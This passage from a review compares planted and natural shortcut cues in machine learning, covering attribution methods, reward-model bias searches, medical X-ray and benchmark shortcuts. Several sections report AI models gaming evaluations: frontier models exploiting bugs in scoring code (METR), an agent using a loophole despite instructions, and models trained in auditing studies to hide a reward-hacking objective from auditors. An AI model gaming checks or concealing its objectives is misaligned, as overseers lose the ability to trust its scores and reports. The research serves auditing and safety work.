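In text, Bastings and colleagues asked whether highlighting methods rank the planted tokens above all others. For a cue of k tokens, their main score, precision, is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the cue. They tested BERT, a pretrained Transformer, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word.

The gradient-times-input method had perfect precision on the LSTM when a single token revealed the label. On long film reviews where the token mattered only if a second one was present, its precision fell to 0.35. On BERT, its precision was only 0.29 to 0.59 even for single tokens. Using the size of the gradient alone gave a precision of at least 0.87 on BERT in all nine combinations of dataset and cue. On the LSTM, its precision was about 0.5 in six of the nine, which for a two-token cue usually means finding one of the two tokens.

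Some natural cues are more complicated than a single token. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which film-review classifiers largely ignored the review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means nothing without the words after it, so a method chosen for its perfect score on single tokens could easily miss this cue. The researchers recommend that developers plant an example of the type of shortcut they suspect and use whichever method finds it best, which helps if the suspicion is right. The methods' scores come from texts that contain the planted tokens, so they don't measure whether an auditor would have chosen to inspect such a text.

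### Hidden preferences in a reward model

These studies date from 2021 and 2022, when people inspected explanations of fairly small classifiers. More recently, researchers have used language models to do the searching. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, looked for features that a reward model likes and people don't. A language model reads sampled answers with their rewards and proposes features that might explain the scores. Other models then rewrite answers to add or remove each feature, which produces counterfactual pairs. The strength of the reward model's preference for a feature A is the average difference in reward,

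R(A) = E[r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)].

A strong language model also judges the pairs, and J(A) is the share in which it prefers the answer with the feature. The researchers call A a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. The search keeps the most promising candidates, generates variations on them and repeats the process.

To estimate what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted three preferences in an ordinary reward model, for lists, section headings and openings such as "Sure". They used the same reward model in both roles, raising the reward for the planted feature in one and lowering it in the other, and added random noise to both. They tested only the first step, in which the language model has to propose the right feature.

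The language model could propose the planted feature even when the signal was very weak compared with the noise. Recall depended heavily on how often the feature appeared in the sampled answers. It was highest when answers with the feature and answers without it were both common, and it fell when the feature was rare or nearly universal.

Each condition had only ten trials. With five successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76%, and with none it still extends up to 28%. The curves therefore show a direction but not precise rates.

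The success with weak signals is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that the language model does more than pick out features that separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. The model may have proposed lists and headings partly because they are familiar chatbot habits. In that case, recall would be lower for an equally strong preference that nobody has written about.

### A search with nothing planted

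Wang and colleagues then searched a real reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, which led a public ranking at the time. They wrote 20 topics, such as debugging code or asking a chatbot about politics, and generated user questions for each. The search produced 17 candidate biases in 7 of the topics. On new questions, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. One was a preference for made-up quotations from named officials in answers about events that never happened.

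The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers to political questions, which the search found by luck. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, and the language model proposed spelling mistakes as a feature, but these lowered the reward model's score. The next variation, repeated words, lowered the score even more. Extra spacing came next and raised the score, which led to triple spaces. The researchers found the same preference in most of the other topics they checked where users want a conversational answer in plain text.

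The recall test would not have predicted this discovery, because triple spaces rarely occur in sampled answers. If a search samples 200 answers, a feature that occurs in 10% of answers is almost certain to appear, while one that occurs in 0.1% has an 18% chance of appearing at all. The language model must then still detect it. Trying variations can find features missing from the samples, but only if the search happens to start from something similar.

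Wang and colleagues accept that they have probably not found every bias, but argue from the recall test that they are unlikely to have missed any obvious and pervasive ones. This is reasonable for features that are common in the answers. But a reward model can have a pervasive preference for a feature that almost never appears in the samples, such as triple spaces. Such preferences could still matter in a long training run, although the researchers caution that a policy may never learn these habits because they are so far from its normal answers.

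A natural bias can also depend on the type of question. For Skywork-V2-8B, lists made an average difference in reward of only 0.02 on a broad mix of questions, but 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. An auditor who tested lists only on the broad mix would have missed this bias.

In a planted test, the experimenter decides what counts as a bias. In the real search, that depended on the judge model and a manual check, so a different judge might have led to a different number of confirmed biases. Some of the 10 that were confirmed are debatable, such as explaining technical terms briefly in brackets, or advising people to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing them distress.

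Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used another method to search reward models, also without planting anything. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, they trained a language model to write rubrics, rewarding it more the more closely a judge using its rubric agreed with the reward model. For a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, the rubrics described a preference for confident answers that accept the user's premise, and they ranked concrete results above accuracy.

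On new pairs of answers, judges using these rubrics agreed with the reward model about 76% of the time. The other 24% might come from biases the rubrics don't mention, from noise, or from using a single rubric for many kinds of question. Sodhi and colleagues could not calculate recall because they had no list of the reward model's real biases.

### The auditing game

Researchers have tested teams of human auditors as well as automatic methods, some of which look for reward hacking in a model's gradients. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues hid a large set of preferences in a chatbot and had four teams investigate it. The researchers listed 52 invented reward-model biases, including that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it is out of place, and that they penalise advice to see a doctor.

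The researchers trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on artificial documents that described these biases as the findings of an Oxford study. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, and new ones described in a prompt. The researchers concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

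A team succeeded if it traced the odd behaviour to this cause and named more than 90% of the biases. Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, in which about one document in 10,000 came from the artificial set. Two of these teams could also use sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model.

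| Team | Access | Result | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the artificial documents. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and found one linked to reward-model biases. Marks and colleagues later discovered that finding the documents didn't require access to the model. When they used the same sentence for an ordinary semantic search of the training data, an artificial document ranked 20th.

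Team 3 found the documents in two ways at about the same time. It wrote the opening words of the model's answers as if they were the model's private notes, and some of the continuations mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. It also searched the data for an invented person's name, which led to an artificial document because the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing the same names. Marks and colleagues regard the success of the name search as an artefact of their set-up and think the method would probably not work in a real audit.

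Documents in the training data explained the cause of the behaviour, which made the game easier than a real audit. Once a team had found the documents, it could list all the biases by searching for more documents or by asking the model. Finding the 52 biases therefore amounted to one discovery. Natural biases in a reward model need not have a common cause, and no document describes them.

In another way, the game was harder than finding a natural shortcut. Marks and colleagues trained the model to hide its objective, whereas anyone who thinks to measure length can detect a natural preference for long answers. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours, despite spending far more time than the others. Because there were only four teams, of different sizes and backgrounds, the results can't show which technique works best, but they suggest that access to the training data matters a great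 deal.

The original model was not public. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same documents but a simpler training method, and trained the model against a program that kept trying to make it confess. Two prompting techniques that had worked on the original failed almost completely on the rebuilt model. One of them, which has the model continue a description of an AI's odd behaviour, exposed the biases in 11.4% of attempts on the original but hardly ever on the new one.

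They did find an internal feature that activated where the model exploited a bias, for example when it added film recommendations or needless decimal places. But they knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who didn't know the answer might have passed over it. They did not run a game with human teams, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped such a team.

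### Planting method and detection rate

The same hidden objective was thus easy or hard to expose depending on how the researchers had trained the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the training. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations showing it. They also used two ways of training the models not to confess, for 56 models in all.

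A language model acted as the auditor, questioning each model and then making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second language model to write many different text openings for the audited model to continue.

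That average combines very different success rates for models trained on documents and models trained on example conversations, although the 14 behaviours were the same in both cases. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of the models trained on documents, depending on how they had learned not to confess. Since the four groups of models are equally large, the rate for models trained on example conversations must average about 31%.

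Success also varied with the behaviour. In ordinary conversation, the auditor detected a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits but excessive deference to users in only 17. When it could also read the transcripts of an automated testing tool, it detected the first in 37 audits and the second in 41. A ranking of tools therefore depends on which behaviours the experimenters chose to plant.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the auditor was told to identify it. The benchmark therefore measures how often an auditor finds a behaviour that is there, but not how often it would report one in a model that has none. In a real audit, nobody knows whether there is anything to find, and checking nine wrong guesses out of ten would take a lot of work.

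Planting can also leave traces that natural training doesn't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity on unrelated text of 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics with that of the original models. The difference alone was enough to identify the fine-tuning topic. These traces were far stronger than those of ordinary chat training, which mixes many topics and aims. The paper recommends adding as much unrelated data as possible when planting a behaviour. A tool that reads such traces would probably find fewer natural behaviours than planted ones.

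### From recall to a count

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a later catch. Planted cues seem to allow the same calculation for a model's natural biases. If a search finds 10 natural biases and recovers a share r of the planted cues, the estimated total number of natural biases is 10/r.

The estimate is only valid if natural biases are as easy to find as planted ones. The best tool's AuditBench rates give an estimate of about 12 if the natural biases resemble behaviours learned from documents, and about 32 if they resemble behaviours learned from example conversations. The rate for biases spread thinly through ordinary preference data is unknown, because measuring it would require a complete list of the natural biases in at least one model. Planted cues can therefore measure how often a search misses similar cues,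 but not how many natural cues it has missed.

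## Observations of shortcuts nobody planted

To learn what natural shortcuts look like, researchers have to study systems that were built for another purpose and turned out to use a shortcut, because planted cues can't show this. The best-documented cases come from medical imaging, language benchmarks, reward models, and the training and evaluation of chatbots and agents.

### Hospital identity and pneumonia

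*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai, with X-rays from a third, in Indiana, kept as an outside test. Pneumonia was the label for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so the hospital was a strong cue for the label.

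A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from both hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the combined images because pneumonia was much more common among Mount Sinai patients. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from NIH, so a rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861.

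The shortcut inflated the score on the two hospitals, but pooling their data did not appear to harm the network elsewhere. Networks trained on only one of the hospitals scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, while the network trained on both scored 0.815. These figures are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the cue by selecting patients, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When Mount Sinai and NIH had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. This is good evidence that the difference in rates caused the gap between the two scores.

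It was harder to tell which parts of the images revealed the hospital. A separate network recognised NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays with more than 99.9% accuracy. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. One especially strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. The token is as crude a cue as a planted hospital tag, but the network could identify the hospital without it.

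Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a shortcut even within one hospital. The researchers noticed only later, when they looked through the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with inverted colours.

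### COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020 many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites and the negative ones came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* reports that other teams had created a different shortcut by taking their negative images from a collection of children aged one to five. Networks trained on those images could have learned to tell children from adults.

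The networks lost half of their predictive performance when DeGrave and colleagues tested them on images from other hospitals. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks trained on a second dataset, whose positive and negative images all came from the same region of Spain.

The researchers first looked for the cues with heat maps, which often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. Because a highlighted marker is only weak evidence that a network uses it, they also edited the images. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

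Shoulder position was another cue, because patients in the two sources were positioned differently. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, the predicted odds rose about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the networks used the cues but not how much each cue contributed to overall accuracy.

Testing at another hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. Both datasets contained differences in patient positioning, and networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If these features correlate with COVID-19 everywhere, a network can use them without losing accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance at new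 hospitals came from these features.

In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, the researchers removed the known cues by avoiding large age differences and low-quality images from publications, and by cropping each X-ray to the lungs. Their networks still learned to use differences between the data sources. The researchers could only suggest possible causes, such as the patient's posture or traces left by a particular X-ray machine.

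More careful data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to detect particular shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other kinds of shortcut. The problem also outlasted the pandemic. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason a review found no clinically usable models, and warns that adding data does not necessarily help.

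### Traces of how people wrote the data

The classic case in language is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a sentence, called the premise, and wrote three more, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the premise (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction).

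Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, although the task should be impossible without the premise. Always choosing the most common label would get 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, the classifier got about 53% right. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a parallel study in which classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

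The cues came from the workers' writing habits. To write a sentence that must be true, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write one that might be true, they added a reason or purpose. To write a false one, they often used "no" or "nobody", or said that someone was sleeping. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example of a sentence that must be true was "There are animals outdoors."

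The classifier's accuracy came from many weak cues, whereas experimenters usually plant a single token. In SNLI, each of the five words most closely associated with contradiction appeared in only 0.1% to 3.2% of the contradictory hypotheses. Length was informative too, as half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral.

To estimate how much full models depended on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test questions into easy ones, which the classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model relied heavily on the cues, although the hard questions may also be harder for other reasons. Since there are three possible labels, the 72.7% score suggests that the model had also learned something about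 inference.

The cues were hard to remove because they were partly valid. A dog is an animal, for example, and a model that ignored this would do worse at the task. Deleting examples could also create new cues. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would then appear only with the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

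### Benchmarks for current language models

These experiments used small models that predate today's chatbots, but newer benchmarks have similar flaws. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
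|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Attempts to repair a benchmark can fail to remove the cue. TruthfulQA v2 replaced a version in which models could often find the answer by picking the odd one out. GoldenSwag is a subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, selected to be harder to answer from the options alone. The selection worked against a model that was only prompted, but a model that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned reached 93% on GoldenSwag from the options alone, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

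Other benchmarks contain clues in the wording of the questions. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers on features such as single words, word pairs and readability measures. They scored the predictions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The score exceeded 0.2 on nine of 19 benchmarks and 0.6 on a few, including one on corporate lobbying.

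The presence of a cue in a benchmark doesn't prove that language models use it. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared how well 44 models did on questions that the simple classifiers had got right and on questions that the classifiers had got wrong. Models from some companies, including OpenAI and Meta, did slightly better on the questions the classifiers had got right. The researchers call this result inconclusive, partly because those questions may be easier. Chandak and colleagues also caution that a model may not use a shortcut when it can see the question.

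Models can use unproblematic strategies to answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined models' written reasoning and found both such strategies and shallow shortcuts. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that models were much more accurate on questions they could also answer from the options alone. But when the researchers counted only the cases in which a shortcut explained this success, accuracy on those questions was slightly lower than on the rest. Accuracy without the question therefore measures how much information the options contain rather than how much shortcuts inflate a model's normal score.

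Photographs used to test for gender bias have the same weakness, because men and women appear with different objects and backgrounds. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports that small changes, such as hiding 10% of the objects or slightly blurring the background, shifted bias scores by up to 175%. A model's apparent response to gender may therefore be partly a response to the rest of the picture.

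### Biases of existing reward models

Any common feature of the preferred answers in a reward model's training data can become a cue for the model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for five suspected biases: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

They made counterfactual pairs by having a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Because both versions were rewritten, any side effects of rewriting were likely to be present in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

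On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about half for random choices. Disagreement was highest for vagueness and jargon, at over 50%. Perfect agreement may be impossible, however, because there were only three judges and another three might have voted differently.

Preferring a feature is sometimes reasonable. The reward models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually did too, so the models disagreed with them on only about 15%. Structure seems to be a partly valid cue because it makes many answers easier to read. Sycophancy was more of a problem when chatbots acted as judges. They chose the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

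Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. These cues are far less predictive than a typical planted one. On the rewritten pairs, however, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

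The researchers suggest that training amplified small imbalances in the data. This is possible, but the rewritten answers used in the comparison exaggerate the feature, for example by replacing "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis". People may accept ordinary technical terms but dislike exaggerated ones, in which case some of the disagreement comes from the artificial test. The imbalance for jargon was also so small that the preference may have had another source.

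One such source is the language model that a reward model is built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used each reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

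The Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". In an earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, the Llama-based one favoured "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one "Love". The language models had the same leanings before they were turned into reward models.

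To confirm the cause, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The gap shrank early in training, then leveled off. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. An existing pair of reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method preserved more of the original language model.

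Unlike a typical shortcut, this bias didn't come from the preference data, so an experimenter can't reproduce it by planting a cue only in that data. The question of what the greatest thing is has no correct answer, so the experiment shows that the starting model matters but doesn't measure a loss of accuracy. Most of the tests also used one-word answers, while reward models usually score long ones.

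### Reward hacking outside planted tests

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* is the clearest account of an accidental flaw in a developer's own training. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026), a safety researcher asked for an analysis of the chatbot's verbal habits to include the two words. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%.

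OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which a reward had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its rate per response was almost 80 times that of the other modes. The habit also spread to those modes through a feedback loop in training.

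OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed the same habit when they tested it. The flaw closely resembles the bonus for particular words that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted in their experiment. It seems to have done little harm, and it was easy to recognise because goblins are out of place in most answers. A similar preference for an ordinary word such as "robust" could have gone unnoticed for longer.

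METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes more serious cases, in which models from several developers got impossibly high scores on tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task's set-up. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had not intended these flaws as tests. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and could identify them as unwanted by users, so a misunderstanding of the task doesn't explain the behaviour.

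Later models also took shortcuts that nobody had planted. METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a 2026 report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). In one case described in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole even though its instructions forbade cheating and workarounds. Such instructions also did not fully prevent hacking in Roth and colleagues' tests with planted shortcuts.

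Such hacks are easy to notice because their scores are impossibly high. A model that used the same bug to get a believable score would attract less attention, so the known cases probably overrepresent obvious hacks.

### How natural cues differ from planted ones

The table compares typical planted cues with the natural ones on record. Every row has exceptions.

| Property | Typical planted cue | Natural cues | Exceptions |
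|---|---|---|---|
| Number at once | One, such as the background in Waterbirds (Sagawa and colleagues) | Several, such as markers, arrows and shoulder position (DeGrave and colleagues) | Natural: one family of creature words (OpenAI). Planted: a background and a watermark (*Peel, Don't Whack*) |
| Location | One known place, such as a hospital tag (Adebayo and colleagues) | Most regions of an X-ray (Zech and colleagues) | Natural: a metal token in the corner (Zech and colleagues). Planted: a blurred background (Adebayo and colleagues) |
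| Partial validity | None, as with invented tokens (Bastings and colleagues) | Some, as with general words (Gururangan and colleagues) or lists (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Natural: left and right markers (DeGrave and colleagues). Planted: remarks about a beer's smell (*Navigating the Shortcut Maze*) |
| How often the cue appears | In every image of one class (Adebayo and colleagues) | Each cue word in at most 3.2% of contradictions in SNLI (Gururangan and colleagues) | Natural: source differences throughout a dataset (DeGrave and colleagues). Planted: a pattern in a few images (*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*) |
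| Predictivity | High, such as 95% in Waterbirds (Sagawa and colleagues) | Often low, such as 65.5% for structured answers (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Natural: a perfect match between data source and diagnosis (DeGrave and colleagues). Planted: a cue no better than chance (*Right for the Wrong Reasons?*) |
| Ease of discovery | The experimenter knows the cue from the start (Bastings and colleagues) | Scanner differences noticed only on later inspection (Zech and colleagues) | Natural: a habit found by counting words (Tech Edition). Planted: a hidden objective that one team failed to find (Marks and colleagues) |

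The number of cues is probably the most important difference for anyone testing a mitigation. Erasing the planted "MGH" tag removes the whole shortcut, but erasing the markers from the COVID-19 X-rays would still let a model use the shoulders, the image edges and perhaps cues nobody has identified.

Some natural cues are crude, though, and planted tags imitate them reasonably well. The metal tokens and side markers are small, visible and medically irrelevant, like the "MGH" tag.

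### Cues missing from the record

Somebody had to notice each natural cue in the table, so the way people look for cues affects which ones get recorded. Testing at another hospital finds cues that stop working there, but not cues that work everywhere. Bharadwaj and colleagues found biases among five features they already suspected. Other discoveries depended on luck, as with the preference for triple spaces, or on a conspicuous word, such as "goblin".

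Natural cues are therefore more likely to be recorded if they are visible, easy to name or harmful in a new setting. Planted cues usually have the same properties, so the difference between planted and natural cues is probably larger than it appears in the table. Some cues may have gone unnoticed because they do little harm, but nobody knows how many.

Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of cues they can't name. The model that scored 93% on GoldenSwag without seeing the questions must have used some pattern in the options. Likewise, the networks that still recognised data sources after researchers cropped the X-rays to the lungs must have used something that remained in the images.

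This approach works best when removing part of the input makes the intended task impossible. It is harder to apply to reward models, because an answer's clarity and some of its factual errors are visible without the prompt. A reward model that predicted people's preferences from the answers alone could be using a shortcut or detecting good writing.

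## Score comparisons across many methods and benchmarks

Researchers can run many methods on many benchmarks and compare the scores to see whether the mitigations that work best against planted cues also work best against natural ones. An early large comparison of artificial and natural tests showed how misleading raw scores can be, although it studied altered images rather than shortcuts.

### Altered images and new photographs

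Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). The synthetic conditions used test pictures altered by methods such as noise, blur, artificial snow and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to make a network fail. The natural conditions used unaltered pictures from other sources, such as ImageNetV2, a second test set made by repeating the procedure behind the original.

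A more accurate classifier tends to do better on every test, so raw scores can make two unrelated tests seem to agree. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a changed one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on the changed test, but it drops 14 points from its standard score, while the first drops 5.

To separate robustness from general accuracy, they defined the effective robustness of a model f as

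ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the changed one. The function β gives the accuracy on the changed test that is normal for a model with that standard accuracy. The researchers estimated it by fitting a line to models that had no special training for robustness. Suppose the line predicts 70% for a model that scores 80% on the standard test, and 80% for one that scores 90%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second of −4 points.

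The researchers then looked at models with special training or much more training data. Effective robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which means that one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Choosing the model that performs best on images with artificial noise therefore gives almost no advantage on new photographs beyond what standard accuracy predicts.

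The correlation was weak partly because standard accuracy already predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, leaving little variation to explain. Among the more accurate models, even the best exceptions scored only about 2 points above the predicted accuracy.

On other natural tests, training on altered images helped. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Models trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods of altering images, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there. One model trained against adversarial attacks reached 22.7 points. Adversarial training also seemed to help with neighbouring video frames, where it gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset. But these models were so much less accurate overall that they scored 8.5 points lower on the changed frames than the same kind of network without adversarial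 training.

Noise and blur are not shortcuts, because they don't predict labels in the training data. The study shows that an artificial test can be a poor substitute for a natural one, but it doesn't measure whether planted shortcuts are poor substitutes for natural shortcuts.

### Which artificial tests predict better

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) asked whether a better choice of corruptions would make artificial tests more useful. They started with 40 corruptions and put two in the same category if training a network on one also protected it against the other, which gave six categories. They then built test sets with three corruptions from each category and compared 21 models on these and on five natural test sets.

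The balanced sets had an average correlation of 0.748 with the natural ones, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C, a standard set of 15 corruptions. Among sets of six corruptions, those drawn from all six categories averaged 0.716, while those drawn from only two averaged 0.668. On ImageNetV2, however, the balanced sets did worse than ImageNet-C (0.785 against 0.857).

These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, without subtracting the drop that is normal for a model of that accuracy. They also had far fewer models. With 21, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0.47 to 0.89, so the advantage of the balanced sets is uncertain.

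An artificial effect can also predict performance under a natural effect it wasn't designed to imitate. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Averaged over all corruptions, scores on artificially altered images correlated at 0.759 with scores on photographs taken in bad weather or at night. For snow the correlation was 0.867, although the artificial snow looks quite different from real snow. For fog it was only 0.349, and artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better, with a correlation of 0.680. These are raw scores, so part of each correlation probably comes from some networks being better overall.

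If the same is true of shortcuts, the best stand-in for a natural cue may be a planted cue that affects the model in a similar way, even if it looks different.

### Twenty-two mitigations on shortcut benchmarks

The main comparison for shortcuts themselves is by Bell and colleagues, who studied 22 training methods, including ordinary training. They built on *Change is Hard* (2023), in which Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare methods on 12 datasets. *Change is Hard* found that existing methods helped with some kinds of difference between training and test data but not others.

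Bell and colleagues first correlated the published worst-group accuracies from pairs of these datasets. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different settings. The method mentioned earlier, which had the best published score on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, was Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). DFR trains a network normally and then refits its last layer on a small dataset with equally sized groups.

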